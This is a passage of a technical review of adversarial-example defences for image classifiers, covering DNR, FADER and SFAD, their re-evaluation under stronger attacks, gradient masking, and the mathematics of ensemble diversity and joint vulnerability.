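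The same DNR defence looked almost unbreakable on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when attacked with standard PGD. On CIFAR-10, however, the line search did slightly worse than standard PGD against NR and the undefended network. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under attack, and a better attack could lower it.

For both NR and DNR, the rejection rate at first rises with the perturbation size ε, because slightly perturbed pictures land far from the training data. Larger perturbations carry them into the region of another class, where neither system can tell them from clean pictures. Sotgiu and colleagues tested sizes up to 5 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10, and found that their attack broke DNR at the larger ones. Neither system has a sharp point of failure, and at the sizes in the table the line search already beat NR on 40% of the digits and 54% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and DNR on 29%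 and 47%. The thesis concludes that its defences help against adaptive attackers only when the perturbation is small.

On CIFAR-10, NR rejected more pictures than DNR at perturbation sizes from 0.1 to 1, but DNR was more accurate because it labelled more of the accepted pictures correctly. So the earlier layers seem to have helped the combiner recover the right class as well as detect attacks.

### The re-evaluation

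Four of DNR's designers later took part in a study that broke it much more thoroughly. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) looked for signs that an attack has failed because of its own faults rather than the strength of the defence. They reran DNR's evaluation on 100 images with ε = 8/255, using 50 PGD steps whose length depended on the size of the gradient, and DNR kept an accuracy of 75%.

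Two of their checks showed that this figure was unreliable. On every picture, the attack's loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps, so the attack had stopped too early. They also removed the limit on the perturbation for ten pictures, and the attack still failed on all ten. An attacker with no limit can replace the picture with one of another class, so these failures must come from a flaw in the attack.

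They then ran more steps and changed how the attack treated the rejection class, so it no longer got trapped there. They also tried APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two losses.

| Attack on DNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original evaluation | 75% |
| PGD with the faults fixed | 3% |
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | 2% |
| APGD with difference-of-logits-ratio loss | 20% |

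The property that makes RBF scores suitable for rejection also explains why the first attack stalled. In the cat and dog example, the slope of the cat score is about 0.04 at −4 and less than a millionth at −8. An attack that moves in proportion to the slope barely moves there. Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence hides the direction the attacker needs, but the adversarial examples still exist. The 20% result has a related cause. The loss used for that result divides by a difference between RBF scores, which are nearly equal far from the training data, so it stops giving the attack useful guidance.

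The drop from 75% to 3% does not directly contradict the 53% in the thesis, because the two tests allow different perturbations. The new test's limit of 8/255 is almost certainly in the L-infinity norm, where it is the usual limit for CIFAR-10. It permits an L2 change of up to 1.74, nearly nine times the 0.2 in the thesis. Sotgiu and colleagues had already found that DNR fails against large perturbations. The new test shows that DNR offers almost no protection at the limit most researchers use. In the same study, an undefended network scored 0%, and one trained on attacked pictures scored 48%. It is still unknown how much of the 53% would remain if the improved attack were run with the thesis's smaller perturbations.

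### FADER, the faster version

RBF SVMs are slow because they compare every new picture with all their support vectors. DNR's four SVMs stored 25,555 support vectors for CIFAR-10. The combiner alone stored 10,000, every example it had trained on.

*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaced each SVM with a small RBF network. The formula is nearly the same, but the designer fixes the number of stored points in advance. Training can then adjust each point's position and γ, whereas an SVM has to pick its points from the training examples and use one γ for all of them. This cut the number of stored points for CIFAR-10 to 1,000. According to Sotgiu's thesis, the memory for those points fell from 311 to 22 megabytes, and the time to classify 5,000 pictures fell from 16.9 to 4.9 seconds. The undefended network took 1.2 seconds, though it ran on a faster type of processor.

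FADER keeps the same layers, the same 10% rejection rate and the same kind of threshold. Crecchi and colleagues describe its robustness as comparable to the original's, which is somewhat generous for DNR. Under the line search, the thesis gives these changes in accuracy:

- MNIST: from 71% to 62%
- CIFAR-10: from 53% to 45%
- ImageNet10: no change, at 55%

Standard PGD was far more effective against the FADER version, leaving 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for the original DNR and 38% for the undefended network. One explanation is that storing fewer points gives worse protection. Another is that the original was never much more robust and its flat scores merely stopped the attack from working. Crecchi and colleagues had noticed that attacks on DNR often got stuck in the rejection regions, so they computed the attack's gradients on a copy of DNR with a smaller γ, which gives gentler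 slopes. Their observation and the later re-evaluation make the second explanation at least plausible for part of the gap.

### Three readings of one network

DNR depends on its base classifiers responding differently to an attack, but their inputs all come from the same network. The three representations are r₁, r₂ and r₃, from the earliest layer to the latest. The network computes r₂ from r₁ and r₃ from r₂ deterministically. If an attack makes r₁ identical to that of a clean picture from another class, r₂ and r₃ will also match that picture's, and all three classifiers will be fooled. The later layers also contain no information about the picture that r₁ lacks. SFAD has the same limitation because it also uses several layers of one network.

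The three classifiers can still disagree, because each uses only part of the information in its layer and later layers can magnify a small change. For example, a perturbation might move r₁ so little that its classifier still scores the original class highest, but move r₃ enough that it resembles another class.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, measured how often this happens in a much deeper, 152-layer network trained to classify CIFAR-10. They attached a linear classifier to each of many layers and attacked the final output with an L-infinity ε of 8/255. Accuracy collapsed only in the last few layers, and the classifiers on earlier layers mostly still gave the original class. When they attacked individual layers instead, the layers split roughly into early, middle and late groups. An attack on one group had little effect on the other two, even when the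 attacked layers came first. Fooling a linear classifier on an early layer is evidently much easier than making the whole representation match another class.

This is evidence that readings of one network can differ under attack, but each of those attacks targeted a single layer. An adaptive attacker targets all of them, which takes little computation because the layers share a network and one backward pass provides the gradients for every reading. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan averaged the layers' logits and attacked the combination, it lost its accuracy at a perturbation size of about 3/255, the same as for the last layer alone. Their own rule, CrossMax, shifts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then uses the third-highest score for each class. It still classified some images correctly at 5/255.

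Their full defence also fed the network several blurred and noisy copies of each picture and combined three such systems. They reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, without training on attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence was considerably less secure than that figure suggested and that gradient masking had distorted the original tests, as it had with DNR.

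DNR's layers are probably not the best choice for getting classifiers that react differently to the same perturbation. On CIFAR-10 it uses three layers near the end of the network, and in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments late layers tended to fail together. The comparison is loose, since DNR's network is far shallower and its base classifiers are not linear. Using earlier layers would also have drawbacks, because they are usually less accurate on clean pictures and give the SVMs longer lists of numbers to compare.

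## SFAD: the detector that states the hypothesis, and what its results show

SFAD (Selective and Feature based Adversarial Detection) has the same basic layout as DNR. Three base classifiers take the outputs of the last three layers of an image network, and a fourth classifier combines their confidence vectors. In *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) used small neural networks instead of DNR's support vector machines and added more ways to flag a picture. They also stated the assumption behind such stacks and reported how often each kind of alarm went off, so their results can serve as a partial test of that assumption.

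### From three layers to thirty numbers

The main networks were small. The MNIST network had six layers and an accuracy of 98.73%, and the CIFAR-10 network had eight layers and an accuracy of 89.11%.

Aldahdooh and colleagues thought that DNR had a weak point. A classifier trained directly on a late layer is just another approximation of the main network, so one would expect it to make many of the same mistakes. Each SFAD base classifier therefore passes the layer's output through four processing blocks, which are meant to make the features of clean pictures more distinctive:

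- **Autoencoder:** This block compresses the layer's output to a sixteenth of its channels, expands it again and adds the original back in. The idea is that a block trained on clean pictures will reconstruct attacked ones badly. The published training loss has no term for reconstruction, so the block learns whatever compression helps classification.
- **Up- and down-sampling:** This block enlarges the output to four times its width and height, then averages it back to the original size.
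- **Noise:** A side branch adds slight random noise before and after the autoencoder, and joins the noisy features to the clean ones.
- **Bottleneck:** Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, reduce the result to 256 channels.

Each base classifier then returns a confidence vector and a selection score, which is low when the classifier should abstain. The second stage receives the three confidence vectors, a total of thirty numbers for ten classes. It has one layer of 128 units and returns its own confidence vector and selection score.

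The second stage is a form of stacking, because it takes the confidence vectors as inputs, though Aldahdooh and colleagues call it a "selective knowledge transfer" classifier and describe it as a form of distillation. All the training pictures are clean. The researchers do not mention held-out predictions in their published procedure, so the second stage may have been trained on the base classifiers' outputs for pictures those classifiers had already trained on.

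### How the classifiers learn to abstain

The selection scores come from *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019), which was designed for ordinary pictures that are hard to classify. The usual approach is to train a network on everything and then set a threshold on its top score, but *SelectiveNet* trains the network to classify and abstain at the same time. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students choose five questions out of ten. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten.

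During training, the network gives each picture a selection score g between 0 and 1. Coverage is the average of these scores, and the designer chooses a target coverage c. The selective loss is

(g₁ℓ₁ + … + gₙℓₙ) / (g₁ + … + gₙ) + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²

where ℓᵢ is the classification loss on picture i. The fraction is a weighted average of the losses, so the network can reduce it by giving low scores to pictures it gets wrong. On its own, this would reward the network for abstaining on everything but the easiest pictures. The second term prevents that by adding a penalty when coverage falls below c, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

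In a made-up example, four pictures have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. The three easy ones have selection scores of 1, the target coverage is 0.9, and λ is 32, the value used in both papers. The table shows the effect of changing the hard picture's selection score.

| Score of the hard picture | Coverage | Weighted loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
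| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The total is lowest when the score is about 0.5. Completely ignoring the hard picture adds more to the total than it removes, because one picture in four is more than the 10% that the target allows.

A network trained only on this loss could learn to ignore the wrong pictures before it had learned useful features. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore added an auxiliary output that classifies every picture. The ordinary classification loss on this output makes up half of the training objective, and the network does not need the output after training. SFAD uses the same arrangement in all four classifiers, with c = 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and c = 1 for MNIST.

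On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the method works a little better than a threshold on the top score. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network had an error rate of 6.79% when it classified every picture. The error rate fell to 2.43% when it classified 90% of them (2.89% for the threshold) and to 0.32% at 70% (0.42% for the threshold). These results concern naturally hard pictures. An attacked picture need not resemble them, so the results do not show that the selection score will fall under attack.

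### The three alarms

SFAD treats a picture as adversarial if at least one of these alarms goes off:

- **Low confidence:** The highest score from the second stage is below a threshold. Aldahdooh and colleagues calculate a threshold for each of the four classifiers and use the highest one here.
- **Low selection score:** At least one of the four classifiers has a selection score below its own threshold.
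- **Mismatch:** The second stage and the main network choose different classes.

SFAD's thresholds are set so that its three alarms together flag at most 10% of clean pictures. The mismatch alarm has no threshold to adjust, so its false alarms take up a fixed part of that 10%. In the comparison with other detectors, SFAD's false positive rate was slightly over the limit, at 10.79% on MNIST and 10.90% on CIFAR-10.

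The following made-up cases show how the alarms differ. The confidence threshold is 0.8 and all the selection thresholds are 0.9.

| Picture of a cat | Main network | Second stage | Lowest selection score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | cat | cat, 0.97 | 0.98 | none |
| Attacked | dog | cat, 0.90 | 0.95 | mismatch |
| Attacked | dog | dog, 0.55 | 0.96 | low confidence |
| Attacked | dog | dog, 0.95 | 0.60 | low selection score |
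| Attacked | dog | dog, 0.97 | 0.97 | none |

### What the designers assumed

In describing the second stage, Aldahdooh and colleagues say they expect an attacked image to produce a different distribution of confidence values from a clean one. They also believe that if an adversarial example is "able to fool one mj, it may not fool the others", where mj is any of the three base classifiers.

They present this as a belief and do not test it separately. It is also worded so weakly that it would be true even if 999 in 1,000 attacked pictures fooled all three classifiers, which would make the stack nearly useless. To judge a defence, one needs to know how often the classifiers differ and under which attacks.

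Another argument in the paper is that an attacker has to get past every detection technique, which should make SFAD harder to beat. This could be true even if the belief about the base classifiers were false. For example, an attack might fool all three classifiers and still set off the selection alarm.

The mismatch alarm comes closest to testing the hypothesis. If the base classifiers usually resisted an attack on the main network, the second stage would often still predict the true class, and its prediction would differ from the main network's.

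### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that set off each alarm. The attacker targeted the main network and was unaware of SFAD. As before, total accuracy counts every flagged picture as a success.

| Attack | Main network correct | Low selection score | Low confidence | Mismatch | Any alarm | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 14.09 | 41.31 | 69.30 | 25.49 | 72.07 | 79.01 |
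| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 12.25 | 53.78 | 87.35 | 42.88 | 88.42 | 89.81 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 9.75 | 9.83 | 99.99 | 59.66 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 0.43 | 33.60 | 43.33 | 0 | 57.57 | 57.91 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.22 | 30.52 | 60.86 | 0.02 | 66.67 | 66.74 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 0.16 | 22.66 | 66.83 | 0.11 | 68.77 | 68.83 |
| PGD, ε = 0.4 | 0.17 | 18.65 | 67.68 | 1.32 | 68.74 | 68.78 |
| DeepFool | 4.79 | 39.06 | 85.76 | 37.50 | 88.45 | 89.80 |
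| Carlini-Wagner | 20.95 | 37.41 | 65.47 | 34.42 | 69.93 | 90.02 |

Under PGD, the second stage almost always predicted the same class as the main network. At ε = 0.05, the main network misclassified 99.57% of the pictures and there were no mismatches, so the second stage predicted the same wrong class every time. Even at ε = 0.4, where the change is plainly visible, the two predictions differed on only 1.32% of pictures.

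Most of the detections under PGD came from the low-confidence alarm. At ε = 0.1 it alone caught 60.86% of the images, and the other two alarms added less than six percentage points. The remaining third got a wrong label and no warning.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack caused far more mismatches, at 37.50% and 34.42%. Both tend to stop close to the main network's decision boundary. Other classifiers have slightly different boundaries, so some of these pictures probably ended up on the correct side of them. This difference between the classifiers is real, but a slightly larger perturbation might remove it.

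A mismatch also does not mean the second stage was right. Under FGSM with ε = 0.4, the main network was 9.75% accurate, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The second stage disagreed with it on 59.66% of pictures, but both may have been wrong in different ways on pictures this badly damaged. Aldahdooh and colleagues expect the classifiers to behave inconsistently on highly degraded inputs.

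On MNIST the second stage disagreed with the main network more often. Among PGD attacks that fooled the main network, the mismatch rate fell as the perturbation grew, from 74.16% at ε = 0.05 to 64.25% at ε = 0.1, 26.86% at ε = 0.2 and 18.69% at ε = 0.4. So the belief has more support for small perturbations of simple digits than for colour photographs.

### What low confidence might mean

PGD produced almost no mismatches, but this does not prove that it fooled all three base classifiers. In the earlier example, the attack fooled only classifier A, yet the average of the scores from A, B and C still favoured the wrong class, with a score of only 0.49. A second stage that behaved this way would agree with the main network but set off the low-confidence alarm. The alarm would then work because the attack had failed to fool two base classifiers, as the designers hoped.

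Another possibility is that the attack fooled all three base classifiers but left each of them unsure. If each gave the wrong class a score of 0.55, the second stage would probably be unsure too. The published results do not include the class each base classifier chose, so they cannot be used to distinguish these cases. Recording those classes for every attacked picture would be a simple, direct test of the belief.

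An experiment by Aldahdooh and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. They removed the processing blocks, separately and together. The table shows total accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Version of SFAD | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network without SFAD | 12.25 | 0.22 | 4.79 |
| No processing blocks | 91.37 | 0.22 | 83.67 |
| Only noise | 87.26 | 0.22 | 84.84 |
| Only up- and down-sampling | 87.71 | 0.22 | 82.70 |
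| Only bottleneck | 91.00 | 5.22 | 89.11 |
| Only autoencoder | 84.64 | 17.72 | 83.71 |
| All except autoencoder | 90.75 | 12.09 | 87.64 |
| All except bottleneck | 88.26 | 13.42 | 88.09 |
| All except noise | 91.27 | 52.68 | 88.32 |
| All except up- and down-sampling | 85.56 | 61.49 | 87.96 |
| All four blocks | 89.81 | 66.74 | 89.80 |

Without the blocks, SFAD's total accuracy under PGD was 0.22%, the same as the main network's, so it flagged essentially none of the misclassified pictures. For these pictures, the second stage must have predicted the same class as the main network with high confidence, and all four selection scores must have been above their thresholds. This strongly suggests that the attack had fooled most or all of the base classifiers, even though it targeted none of them. The pictures scored as more normal than clean pictures, since the thresholds allow up to 10% of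 clean pictures to be flagged.

This is the paper's clearest evidence against the belief, at least for plain classifiers attached to late layers of one network. It also supports the designers' complaint that such classifiers only approximate the main network.

Together, the four blocks raised total accuracy to 66.74%. Removing either the autoencoder or the bottleneck cut it to less than 14%, and alone they reached 17.72% and 5.22%, respectively. The full system's mismatch rate was still only 0.02%, however, so the blocks lowered the second stage's confidence in the wrong class but almost never changed its prediction.

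The blocks made much less difference on the other attacks, and would have looked like a modest improvement in an evaluation without PGD. The version without them did slightly better than the full system under FGSM at ε = 0.1, but was about six percentage points worse under DeepFool and 14 to 16 points worse under FGSM at ε = 0.2 and 0.4.

### Attacks made on a different network

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested SFAD against a grey-box attacker. They trained two substitute networks with different designs from the main network, attacked those, and ran SFAD on the resulting pictures. The substitutes were 86.93% and 88.38% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, close to the main network's 89.11%.

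With PGD on CIFAR-10, these attacks were much more effective against SFAD, although one would expect them to be weaker because the attacker knows less. The percentages in brackets are the share of pictures that SFAD flagged.

| PGD, ε | Made on the main network | Made on the first substitute | Made on the second substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57.91% (57.57%) | 26.32% (20.70%) | 23.00% (18.56%) |
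| 0.075 | 63.72% (63.59%) | 18.31% (13.18%) | 14.67% (10.36%) |
| 0.1 | 66.74% (66.67%) | 17.67% (12.60%) | 13.90% (9.60%) |
| 0.2 | 68.83% (68.77%) | 24.54% (19.64%) | 23.27% (19.35%) |
| 0.4 | 68.78% (68.74%) | 36.11% (31.76%) | 56.58% (54.21%) |

At ε = 0.1, SFAD flagged 12.60% and 9.60% of the transferred attacks, about the same rate as for clean pictures. Over 80% of the attacked pictures were misclassified and not flagged. Mismatches were again rare, at 0.91% and 1.96%.

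A likely explanation is that running PGD directly on the main network pushes its late layers to unusual values, which the processing blocks respond to. The main network still misclassifies a picture made on a substitute network, but responds to it more as it would to an ordinary picture of the wrong class. Aldahdooh and colleagues similarly suggest that transferred PGD examples have different features from those made directly.

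Other detectors show the same pattern. In their review of detection methods, Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors, using a substitute network that differed from the main one by just one layer. With PGD on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity ε of 16/255, SFAD detected 52.90% of successful direct attacks and 8.87% of successful transferred ones. LID, which uses distances between a picture's features and those of its nearest neighbours, detected 99.22% and 0.84%. So a detector can be very good at recognising pictures made by running PGD on the main network, yet miss most of those that were made on a substitute and also fool the main network.

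The effect did not appear in every test. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SFAD detected 5.91% of direct PGD attacks at 16/255 and 55.19% of transferred ones. On MNIST, total accuracy against PGD at ε = 0.2 was 68.09% for direct attacks, and 99.34% and 97.11% for attacks transferred from the two substitutes, partly because many of the transferred attacks failed to fool the main network. On CIFAR-10, transferred DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks were also less successful than direct ones, and total accuracy against the transferred attacks was at least 96%.

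### Smaller and more confident attacks

The SFAD paper's breakdown by alarm starts at ε = 0.05 for PGD, which is larger than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). The review gives separate results for smaller perturbations, and SFAD did much worse on some of them. The table lists SFAD's detection rates for successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 10.90%.

| PGD limit | Largest possible L2 change | Attacks detected |
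|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.25 | 0.25 | 34.95% |
| L2, 0.3125 | 0.31 | 24.08% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 10.95% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 1.74 | 29.49% |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 3.48 | 52.90% |

As the perturbation grows, detection first falls and then rises. The smallest attacks may leave the picture near a decision boundary, where confidence is low, and the largest may push the network's features far from anything in the training data. At an intermediate L2 limit of 0.5, SFAD flagged attacked pictures no more often than clean ones, apparently because they look like normal members of the wrong class. The two norms involve different versions of the attack, so the rows do not form a single scale, but they show that a good result at large ε does not guarantee one at small ε.

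The high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack is a more direct test of the low-confidence alarm. The SFAD paper describes the system as "partially robust" to this attack on CIFAR-10, at a rate of 57.76%, and fully robust on MNIST. The review reports the same 57.76% for an ε of 8/255, but only 33.94% for 16/255. The attack was also fairly weak at 8/255, where the main network still labelled 46.51% of the pictures correctly, compared with 18.96% at 16/255.

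Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that a defender could respond to more confident attacks by choosing different layers for the base classifiers. That may help, but only after the defender has seen the attack.

SFAD did worst on Tiny-ImageNet, where the main network was 65% accurate and the second stage received 600 numbers instead of 30. It flagged 16.38% of clean pictures but only 7.62% of successful PGD attacks at 8/255, so an alarm was evidence against such an attack.

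### SFAD and DNR compared

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested SFAD (false positive rate 10.90%) and DNR (10.01%) on the same CIFAR-10 network. The table also includes NIC (Neural-network Invariant Checking), another detector that trains only on clean pictures, with a false positive rate of 10.08%. NIC learns the normal range of activity in each layer and how each layer normally relates to the next, and flags departures from either. The FGSM, PGD and high-confidence rows are averages over several perturbation sizes.

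| Attack on CIFAR-10 | DNR | SFAD | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.23% | 80.14% | 63.15% |
| PGD | 18.23% | 41.20% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 44.15% | 87.68% | 61.68% |
| High-confidence Carlini-Wagner | 29.85% | 45.85% | 73.29% |
| DeepFool | 30.20% | 89.57% | 84.91% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 52.86% | 93.91% | 61.88% |
| HopSkipJump (black-box) | 38.81% | 95.57% | 67.53% |
| Rotating and shifting the picture | 56.20% | 92.90% | 48.77% |

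SFAD detected more attacks than DNR in every row, and also on MNIST. The comparison may be a little unfair to DNR, because the benchmark used standard settings for DNR's support vector machines without tuning them for each dataset. Still, the differences are large, and the experiment with the processing blocks suggests that much of SFAD's advantage under PGD comes from those blocks, which have no equivalent in DNR.

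NIC's perfect score on PGD shows that these attacks left a clear trace in the main network, but SFAD's alarms missed most of it. A confidence vector keeps only ten numbers from a layer that may have thousands, so whatever was unusual about the layer can be lost. This is a drawback of building a detector around confidence vectors, but the approach also has benefits, as SFAD did better than NIC on all three black-box attacks and on DeepFool. The review did not test NIC on transferred attacks, so NIC's score may depend on PGD having run directly on the main network, as LID's did.

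All three columns assume an attacker who is unaware of the detector.

### An attacker who knows about SFAD

Aldahdooh and colleagues expect SFAD's performance to drop if an attacker fools both the main network and the detector, though they think such an adaptive attack would be very hard. In place of testing one, they used the high-confidence attack, which makes the main network more confident in its mistake but does not target the second stage or the selection scores.

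Besides fooling the main network, an adaptive attacker would have to make the second stage choose the same wrong class, raise its score for that class above the threshold, and keep all four selection scores high. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD already achieves the first of these on almost every picture, although it isn't designed to. Transferred PGD often achieves all three, also without being designed to. The designers expect an adaptive attack to be very difficult, but these results make that hard to accept without a test.

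The attacker could also compute gradients through the whole system, since every part of it is a neural network. The random noise should not interfere, because the software layer SFAD uses to add it is normally active only during training. An attack could still stall for technical reasons, as the first attacks on DNR did, so a failed attempt would need careful checking before anyone treated it as evidence for SFAD.

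Other detectors have done poorly against attacks designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined by targeting each one, and in *USAD* (2026) a more recent detector caught none of the examples from an attack designed against it. These were different systems, so the results do not measure how well SFAD would detect such attacks.

No published work seems to test SFAD against an adaptive attacker. In the journal version, which has the same title, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2022) still assume that the attacker does not know about the detector, and they leave the adaptive case for future work.

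## The diversity argument and its premises

SFAD is based on the belief that a perturbation which fools one base classifier may not fool the others. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) make a more general form of this argument in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. Their argument is about ensembles, which are groups of models combined by averaging, voting or a similar rule. Each model has a set of small perturbations that make it misclassify a given picture. A perturbation that fools several models must belong to all of their sets, so a smaller overlap leaves the attacker fewer options.

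The claim that a stack protects a system rests on four premises:

1. A perturbation made for one model often fails on another.
2. The models in the stack differ in the way that matters, which means that they fail on different perturbations.
3. The second stage turns disagreement into a right answer or a rejection.
4. The attacker does not aim at all the models.

If perturbations often fail to transfer between models, and this holds for the models in the stack, an attack on one of them will usually cause disagreement. It may well not hold for DNR and SFAD, because their base classifiers all take their input from the same network.

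When an attack fools one model but not the others, the system survives only if its second stage responds correctly to their disagreement.

Security against every attacker requires a further premise. The defender can assume that nobody will target all the models, as Kariyappa and Qureshi explicitly do. Their attacker knows the training data and the architecture but not the target models' parameters, and so attacks a substitute ensemble. Alternatively, the defender can show that no perturbation within ε fools all the models at once, which is a much stronger claim about how the models differ. With a proof of that claim and a reliable second stage, security would not depend on what the attacker knows or how often attacks transfer.

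### Transfer rate and joint vulnerability

Transfer rate is easy to confuse with joint vulnerability. The transfer rate from model A to model B is the share of adversarial examples made for A, and successful against it, that also fool B, so it depends on how the attacker made them. Joint vulnerability is the share of images for which at least one perturbation within ε fools every model. This share is the same whatever attack is used, though testing with a weak attack can underestimate it.

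Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, call an ensemble "unanimity-robust" on a picture if no perturbation within ε makes all its models choose the same wrong class. They specify the same class because a system that requires agreement would reject the picture if the models chose different wrong classes.

The transfer rate can be zero while joint vulnerability is 100%. In a made-up example, a picture has two pixels, measured in arbitrary units. A model's margin is its score for the true class minus its score for the wrong one, so a negative margin means a mistake. Model A's margin is 1 plus the change in the first pixel, and Model B's is 1 plus the change in the second.

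| Change to the two pixels | L2 size | A's margin | B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1.1, 0) | 1.10 | −0.1 | 1 |
| (0, −1.1) | 1.10 | 1 | −0.1 |
| (−1.1, −1.1) | 1.56 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The most efficient attack on A changes only the first pixel, and B's margin stays at 1 however large that change is. The same is true with A and B swapped, so neither attack transfers. Yet with ε = 1.6, the diagonal change in the last row is allowed and fools both. A researcher who measured only transfer would wrongly conclude that no allowed change fools both models.

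The transfer rate is the right measure against an unaware attacker, because the attack was made for the main network and fools the other models only by accident. An adaptive attacker searches for a perturbation that fools every model, so the relevant measure is joint vulnerability. Even blind search greatly improves this attacker's odds. If each perturbation has an independent 2.7% chance of fooling the whole stack, a single attempt will probably fail, but an attacker who can test 100 of them on a private copy has a 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰, or 94%, chance of finding one that works. Following gradients is usually much faster than blind search.

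### What independence is worth

A stack looks very strong if its models fail independently. An attack that fools each of three models 30% of the time would then fool all three 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time.

Now suppose that 25% of perturbations fool all three models because of a shared weakness, and that the remaining failures are independent. For each model's failure rate to stay at 30%, each must fail on one in fifteen of the other perturbations. All three then fail together on 25% + 75% × (1/15)³, or 25.02%, of perturbations. This is about nine times the 2.7% expected if all failures were independent, although each model's own failure rate is unchanged. With ten models, the joint failure rate would be 0.0006% if all failures were independent, but still about 25% with the shared weakness.

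Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, turn this comparison into a measure by dividing the rate at which an attack makes all the models choose the same wrong class by the product of the models' individual rates. Independent failures should give a value near 1. The shared-weakness case gives 9.3, if the models also agree on the wrong class.

Checking pairs of models would expose this weakness, because a perturbation that fools one model fools another 84% of the time instead of 30%. But checking pairs is not always enough. With three models, each pair can fail together on exactly 9% of perturbations, as independence predicts, while the rate at which all three fail together can be anywhere from 0% to 9%.

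The next table shows how different second stages would handle the two cases, assuming that all fooled models choose the same wrong class. The "perfect" combiner picks a correct model whenever there is one.

| Combiner | Independent: right / rejected / wrong | Shared weakness: right / rejected / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97.3% / 0% / 2.7% | 75.0% / 0% / 25.0% |
| Majority vote | 78.4% / 0% / 21.6% | 74.0% / 0% / 26.0% |
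| Reject unless all agree | 34.3% / 63.0% / 2.7% | 61.0% / 14.0% / 25.0% |

When failures are independent, most of the benefit depends on the second stage. A majority vote is wrong eight times as often as the perfect combiner, and the unanimity rule avoids those errors only by rejecting most of the attacked pictures. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Synergy-of-Experts* that always choosing the best model is at least as accurate as voting, since a correct majority always contains a correct model. But identifying the best model requires the true label. Their system therefore trains each model to estimate the probability it has given to the true class, and uses the prediction of the model with the highest estimate. That estimate can be wrong, and an attacker can target it too.

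The best way to combine the outputs may also depend on the size of the perturbation. *CEAR* (2026) compares ways of combining models whose robustness can be guaranteed up to some perturbation size. For small perturbations, the best method preserved the consensus with a geometric median, a kind of average that a single outlier barely moves. Giving more weight to the models that remained reliable worked better for larger ones.

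No combiner helps much if the base models are weak enough. If an attack fools each of three models 95% of the time, all three are wrong on 86% of pictures even when their failures are independent. Under the same independence assumption, a majority vote is worse than a single model whenever the attack fools each model more than 50% of the time. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, similarly found that ensembles of Android malware detectors improved robustness when the base classifiers were already robust enough, but had no reliable effect when they were vulnerable.

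### The cost of fooling several linear models

Probabilities describe how often a given attack succeeds. Estimating joint vulnerability requires finding how large a perturbation must be to fool every model, which can be calculated exactly for linear models.

Suppose N models all classify a picture correctly with margin m. When the attacker adds a perturbation v, the margin of model i becomes m + gᵢ·v, where gᵢ is the gradient of its margin and the dot means multiplying pixel by pixel and summing. Suppose also that all the gradients have length 1 and that every pair has the same cosine ρ. Two gradients point the same way if their cosine is 1, are at right angles (orthogonal) if it is 0, and point in opposite directions if it is −1.

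Fixing the gradient length only sets the scale of a model's scores. Multiplying the scores by ten would multiply both the margin and the gradient by ten, so the same perturbation would still fool the model. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) likewise divides each model's margin by the model's sensitivity to the input before comparing models.

The smallest perturbation that brings every margin to zero follows in four steps:

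1. Every model must satisfy gᵢ·v ≤ −m.
2. Adding up these N conditions gives (g₁ + … + g_N)·v ≤ −Nm.
3. A dot product can't be more negative than minus the product of the two lengths. So the length of v is at least Nm divided by the length of the summed gradients.
4. The squared length of that sum is N + N(N − 1)ρ, because each of the N gradients contributes 1 and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ.

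The L2 size of v is therefore at least

m · √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

and the attacker can achieve exactly this by moving directly against the sum of the gradients, which lowers all the margins equally.

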